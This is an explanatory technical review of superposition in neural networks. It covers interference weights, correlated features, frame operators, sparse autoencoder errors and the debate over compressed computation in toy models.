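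The note reuses the 2022 toy model, where the effective weight from feature j to feature i is their overlap. The model only has to reproduce its input, so with 100 features in 20 dimensions, 100 of the 10,000 weights are real and the other 9,900 are interference. The interference weights are not small, because if every direction has length one, the lower bound on total squared overlap makes the typical one at least 0.20.

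Olah and colleagues separate real weights from interference weights in two ways. They set one weight at a time to zero and measure how much the loss rises, since only removing a real weight should raise it. They also train a second copy of the model from a different random start and plot the two sets of weights against each other. In briefly trained models, the real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. With full training, the real weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights still disagreed but became more structured.

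The disagreement between copies supports treating interference as frozen randomness, but the structure within each copy conflicts with treating that randomness as Gaussian. In fully trained models with very sparse features, Olah and colleagues found no tidy geometry, yet no interference weight exceeded a certain ceiling. A Gaussian has no ceiling, so a theory that assumes random directions would predict too many large overlaps.

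Overlaps also depend on which features occur together. One experiment used two sets of 100 features, and only one set could be active on a given input. Weights between the sets varied more than weights within a set, and some were very large and negative. This is probably because a negative overlap between features that never occur together does no harm, since the ReLU resets the absent feature to zero. The typical size of all overlaps would therefore overstate the actual interference, and an expansion would have to weight each overlap by how often it causes interference.

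Discarding small weights is not enough to remove interference weights, because real and interference weights can overlap in size. They did in a second toy model, which had 128 features in 16 dimensions, a less trivial task, and roughly 200 real weights among 16,384. They appear to overlap in language models too. Testing every weight's effect on the loss would take too much computation for a large model, since ten million features have 10¹⁴ possible connections. Olah and colleagues tried measures that need less computation, such as a connection's average effect on the data. These classified individual weights imperfectly but were more promising for finding the weights that reduce the loss most.

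They think alignment researchers can probably ignore interference weights, but are "not fully convinced". The weights are part of the network, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a model. An attacker could exploit a weight even if it makes no difference to the average loss.

Small models provide some evidence that superposition contributes to adversarial examples. Shi and colleagues report that the vulnerability of the 2022 toy models more than tripled as superposition formed. They also describe experiments by Stevinson and co-authors in which attacks closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes to distinguish, all 1,000 attacks failed. It is still unknown whether superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples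 in large networks.

In the small model of interference, someone who can nudge every feature value can change one reading by up to √(1 + 10) ≈ 3.3 times the total size of the nudge. Without overlaps, the limit would be 1 times. The 10 is the sum of squared overlaps that appeared in the loop. An expansion averaged over ordinary inputs would not contain this worst-case factor, so a safety guarantee would need a separate bound on it.

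Olah and colleagues raise another difficulty with writing the observed weights as real weights plus noise. Suppose two features share one dimension as +1 and −1, and a layer has to double both. Adding the weights each feature requires gives 2 + 2 = 4, but a single weight of 2 doubles both. The combined weight is closer to the maximum of the two requirements than to their sum. A diagram expansion that adds one coupling per feature would count this weight twice.

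### Features that help each other

In the small model, each feature was active independently of the others, but features in real text are often correlated. For example, a passage that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) tested superposition with such correlations.

They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing common function words. For each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, they recorded which of these words appeared, ignoring order and repetition, as a list of 10,000 zeros and ones called a "bag of words". An autoencoder like the 2022 toy model then compressed each of 1.6 million such lists into fewer dimensions and reconstructed it. As in a toy model, the correct features are known, but their correlations come from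 real text.

Two words that always appear together are enough to show how interference can help. Store both in one dimension with weight 1/√2. The reading of the first word is

½f₁ + ½f₂,

which equals f₁ whenever f₁ = f₂. Half of the correct answer comes from interference. More generally, if the data vary along only d directions, a linear autoencoder of width d can reconstruct them exactly. The interference in feature i is then (1 − |wᵢ|²)fᵢ, which is proportional to the signal.

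Constructive interference also needs smaller weights. If a model keeps 10,000 words readable by filtering out interference, each word needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to about 10,000. If it instead projects the data onto 1,000 shared directions, the squared weights add up to only 1,000. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, therefore favours constructive interference.

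In an artificial test with 12 features correlated in a cycle, the ReLU autoencoder arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions it used antipodal pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own direction. In the text experiment, the months of the year formed a circle. No two months were perpendicular, yet a linear decoder explained 98% of their variance. Words also formed clusters by meaning. The clusters were distinct at width 200 and weaker at width 800, but adding weight decay at width 800 made them distinct again.

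How well the model reconstructed a word could depend heavily on the other words in the passage. It could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when that was the only active word, but it explained more than half of the word's variance in real passages. The other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the validation passages that contained it. Subtracting all interference as noise would make the reconstruction worse in those passages.

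Filtering was still necessary despite constructive interference. In a model of width 800, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could explain at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached that threshold only with the ReLU, and the remaining 5,405 presumably missed it with either decoder. The ReLU and a negative bias also stopped "Beatles" from appearing when only the related words were present.

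These results weaken the assumption that interference is independent of the signal. For fixed directions, the variance of the error in reading feature i is

Σⱼ Σₖ gᵢⱼ gᵢₖ Cⱼₖ,

where both sums leave out i and Cⱼₖ is the covariance between features j and k. The independent-feature estimate keeps only the terms with j = k. An expansion for real features would use the full covariance matrix as its propagator, and it would need one average error for inputs where feature i is present and another for inputs where it is absent.

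For example, suppose that feature i usually appears with nine others, each of which adds 0.05 to its reading, and that its own contribution is 0.55. With all ten active, the reading is 1. The nine companions alone give 0.45 and feature i alone gives 0.55, so a threshold of 1/2 narrowly separates these two cases. If the features were independent and their directions random, the nine others would instead contribute about ±0.095. Averaging over the signs of the overlaps would miss both the companions' help in raising the reading to 1 and the risk that they cause a false activation.

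Some ordered arrangements don't come from interference. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to classify whether one American city lies north, south, east or west of another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so there were no correlations to exploit, but two directions in the city vectors still encoded the cities' coordinates. Keeping only those directions reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%. Seattle and Portland overlap because their coordinates are similar, so the overlap carries information needed for the task. Anyone who treated each city as a separate field would mistake this overlap for an interaction.

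The experiments use a simple autoencoder, although similar clusters and circles appeared in a two-layer transformer trained to recall words. Prieto and colleagues do not yet have a complete theory of when constructive interference dominates and when filtering does.

### Effects that no single pair reveals

Thousands of overlaps can have a large combined effect even if none of them stands out. Ivanov and colleagues study such effects with the frame operator,

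F = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + … + wₘwₘᵀ,

where each term is a d × d matrix. Applying F to an activation vector reads every feature and writes the readings back, as in the small model of interference.

Their example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" point to the corners of a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along an axis perpendicular to it. F stretches every vector in the plane by 3/2 and every vector along the axis by 2, and these factors are its eigenvalues. For directions of length one, the inverses of these eigenvalues are the familiar shares of a dimension for a triangle and an antipodal pair, 2/3 and 1/2. The two groups do not interfere with each other, and one can see this from F even after relabeling the features or rotating the space.

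Checking only the typical size of overlaps can miss structure shared by many features. In the small model, 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions have overlaps of about ±0.03, and F stretches no direction by much more than a factor of 17. If every direction leans slightly towards one common direction, so that the average overlap rises from 0 to 0.03, no single pair looks unusual, but F stretches the common direction by a factor of more than 300. With ten active features, the readout for every absent feature is then about 0.3 too high. A diagram expansion would have to treat the common direction exactly, because each pass multiplies the signal along it by hundreds. It could still treat the other directions as weak noise after dividing by the average stretch.

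The frame operator F contains only part of the information in the complete table of overlaps, although the two have the same nonzero eigenvalues. For example, six features at the corners of a regular hexagon give F = 3 times the identity, and so do six features at the corners of two identical equilateral triangles placed on top of each other, even though the second arrangement contains three pairs of indistinguishable features. Ivanov and colleagues therefore also track how each feature's length is divided among the eigenspaces of F, which are the sets of directions that F stretches equally.

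In the best case, every feature lies in one eigenspace and interferes only with other features there. This would give a precise meaning to the "local interactions" of the field proposal, and each eigenspace would have its own small theory. Ivanov and colleagues prove that this case occurs when the features' shares of a dimension add up to exactly the layer's width. They trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features and widths from 16 to 512, and the total was close to the width throughout.

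That total is a weak test in narrow layers. At width 16, random directions would use 98.6% of the available dimensions, even though each feature would be spread over many eigenspaces. At width 512 they would use only 67%, so a total close to the width is much better evidence there. Ivanov and colleagues also directly measured how features were divided among eigenspaces and found that very sparse features, which most interest people who study superposition, were more spread out. No one has yet shown that the features of a large trained network separate in this way.

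### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The Gaussian remainder that Vaintrob suggests is the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. In 2024 Wes Gurnee published a test of whether such errors behave like random noise. He replaced a language model's activations with their SAE reconstructions and measured how much the predicted next words changed, then repeated this with random errors of the same size. According to Claflin's *Feature Integration Spaces* (2026), Gurnee found that the change was 2 to 4.5 times larger with the SAE errors than with the random ones.

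Claflin repeated the test on OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, using an SAE with 50,000 features. The SAE explained 86% of the variance at a middle layer, but its errors changed the model's predictions 3 times as much as random errors did, as measured by KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

This rules out noise spread equally over all directions, but not Gaussian noise with the measured covariance. When errors are small, the KL divergence grows with the square of the error, so its average depends mainly on how much variance lies in directions that affect the output. Suppose the predictions depend on 100 of 1,000 directions. Noise spread equally over all directions puts 10% of its variance in those 100. If an SAE error of the same size put 30% there, both it and Gaussian noise with the same covariance would cause about three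 times as much KL divergence.

A more serious problem is that the error may depend on which features are present. Claflin trained a second model to predict the SAE's error from its feature values, using a linear part and products of pairs of features. Together, these reduced the reconstruction error by 23% and lowered the ratio from 3 to 2.1. If this result holds, drawing the remainder from a single fixed Gaussian would discard a predictable part of it, and the Gaussian's mean would have to change with the active features.

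Almost all of the improvement came from the linear part. This is surprising, because an SAE already reconstructs activations with a linear map of its feature values. If that map minimises the squared error, no linear map of the same values can predict the remaining error. The second model may have corrected an imperfectly trained SAE, or used feature values that the reconstruction had left out. So the result is stronger evidence about that particular SAE than about the network. Claflin also acknowledges that a much larger SAE could learn some of these combinations.

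The products of pairs are more interesting for field theory because a term in which two features jointly shift the remainder corresponds to a vertex with three legs, which an expansion could include. But on their own, the products reduced the excess change in predictions by only 0.9%. When Claflin trained all the parts together, the linear part reduced the KL divergence by 50.9%, and adding the products raised this to 51.9%. In this model, a three-legged vertex would be a small correction to a linear effect that the Gaussian picture also left out. Claflin interprets the products as evidence that networks encode how concepts combine, and supports this by changing one of 7,500 secondary features. He chose that feature for its strong response to the test texts, so the experiment provides little evidence about how common such effects are.

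The remainder also depends on how good the SAE's features are. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. An SAE could therefore score low on leftover "noise" because its dictionary is flexible, even if its features have little connection to the network's own. A full test of Vaintrob's proposal would replace the remainder with random draws that match both its covariance and its dependence on the active features. Neither Gurnee's comparison nor Claflin's does this.

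### The dispute over compressed computation

The field picture also assumes that trained networks compute with overlapping features. In 2025 Dan Braun and co-authors presented a toy model that seemed to do so. It had 50 ReLU neurons and learned to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse features, each between −1 and 1. Computing 50 of them perfectly and ignoring the rest gives an average loss of 0.0833 per feature, because the loss on each ignored feature is 1/6. The trained model did better, which suggested that its neurons were computing more than 50 functions.

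Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to interference in the task. Braun's model stored its features as random directions in 1,000 dimensions and had a residual connection that carried the input past the neurons. A feature read from that connection also included about ±0.03 of every other active feature. The neurons therefore had to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where the mixing matrix M corrects these overlaps.

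When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. A model trained with mixing also lost the advantage as soon as they continued training it without mixing. When they varied the strength of random mixing, the advantage grew until the entries of M were about 0.03 and then shrank. The neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 directions with the largest eigenvalues of M.

The extra task probably lowers the loss because it makes the eigenvalues of the target's linear part unequal. Since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, that linear part is M plus half the identity. Without mixing, all 100 of its eigenvalues are 1/2. With a symmetric random M of strength 0.03, they range from about −0.1 to 1.1. Fifty neurons can then cover the directions with the 50 largest eigenvalues and lose little by dropping the rest. This would cut the linear part of the error by about two-thirds, although such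 neurons would reproduce |x|/2 less well. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain the trained model, and weights they built from M reproduced the pattern of losses but not their full size.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, leaving only the ReLU task. Under squared error, their network still learned half the features and ignored the others. They then trained it on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily relative to small ones. For example, an error of 0.75 on each of two features gives a higher total loss than errors of 0 and 1 under squared error (1.125 against 1), but a lower one under the fourth power (0.63 against 1).

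With this change, the network learned all 100 features about equally well for every exponent tested between 2.5 and 8. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Moving the activations for one feature onto another feature's neurons always switched the largest output to the second feature. The best baselines without superposition had losses about 26 times higher.

The trained network also lets us test whether one can average over random connections. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced its weights with simplified ones that kept only three overall numbers and the pattern of which features connect to which neurons. They did the same for artificial patterns with five neurons per feature. The table gives each loss as a multiple of the trained network's.

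| Pattern of connections | Loss |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.90 |
| Random, equal number of features per neuron | 1.67 |
| Random, with overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Equal numbers, with overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| The trained network's own pattern | 1.13 |

Vaintrob's theory of the denoiser treats almost any random pattern as close to optimal. Here, a random pattern has a loss 68% higher than the trained pattern under the same simplification. The exact pattern matters little once the overlaps are even, so a theory could still average over patterns, but only those with few large overlaps. Both results may be right, since the networks have different tasks, sizes and losses.

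The interference in this network is neither very weak nor equally likely to be positive or negative. Two features share about 0.56 neurons on average, so many pairs share none, and a pair that shares one has an overlap of roughly 0.18. The main overlaps are all positive, although small negative weights elsewhere compensate for some of them. The theory would also need to predict an average fourth power. The small model's formula, 3/s, gives an excess kurtosis of 1.5 for two active features, which makes the average fourth power 50% larger than that of a Gaussian with the same variance.

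The network partly suppresses interference by shrinking its outputs to about 0.81 of their correct size. A simple calculation shows why it shrinks them so much. If c is the overall factor, A the total fourth power of the correct outputs and B that of the interference at full strength, the loss is roughly

A(1 − c)⁴ + Bc⁴.

This is smallest at c = 0.81 when B is only 1.3% of A. The fourth power keeps the penalty for a moderate error on the active features small, so even weak interference causes a large correction. An expansion would have to determine c and the interference together, because each depends on the other.

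The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Heimersheim is the senior author of both, and the later paper accepts that the original model's advantage came from mixing. In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues conclude that the newer experiments support computation in superposition within the tested model. They note that Bhagat and colleagues' curves came from single runs without error bars, and that the later network resembles the 2024 construction of Hänni and colleagues only in its sparse sharing of neurons. The later network has one layer and no error correction, so it cannot show whether training would also find a way to stop interference from building up across layers.
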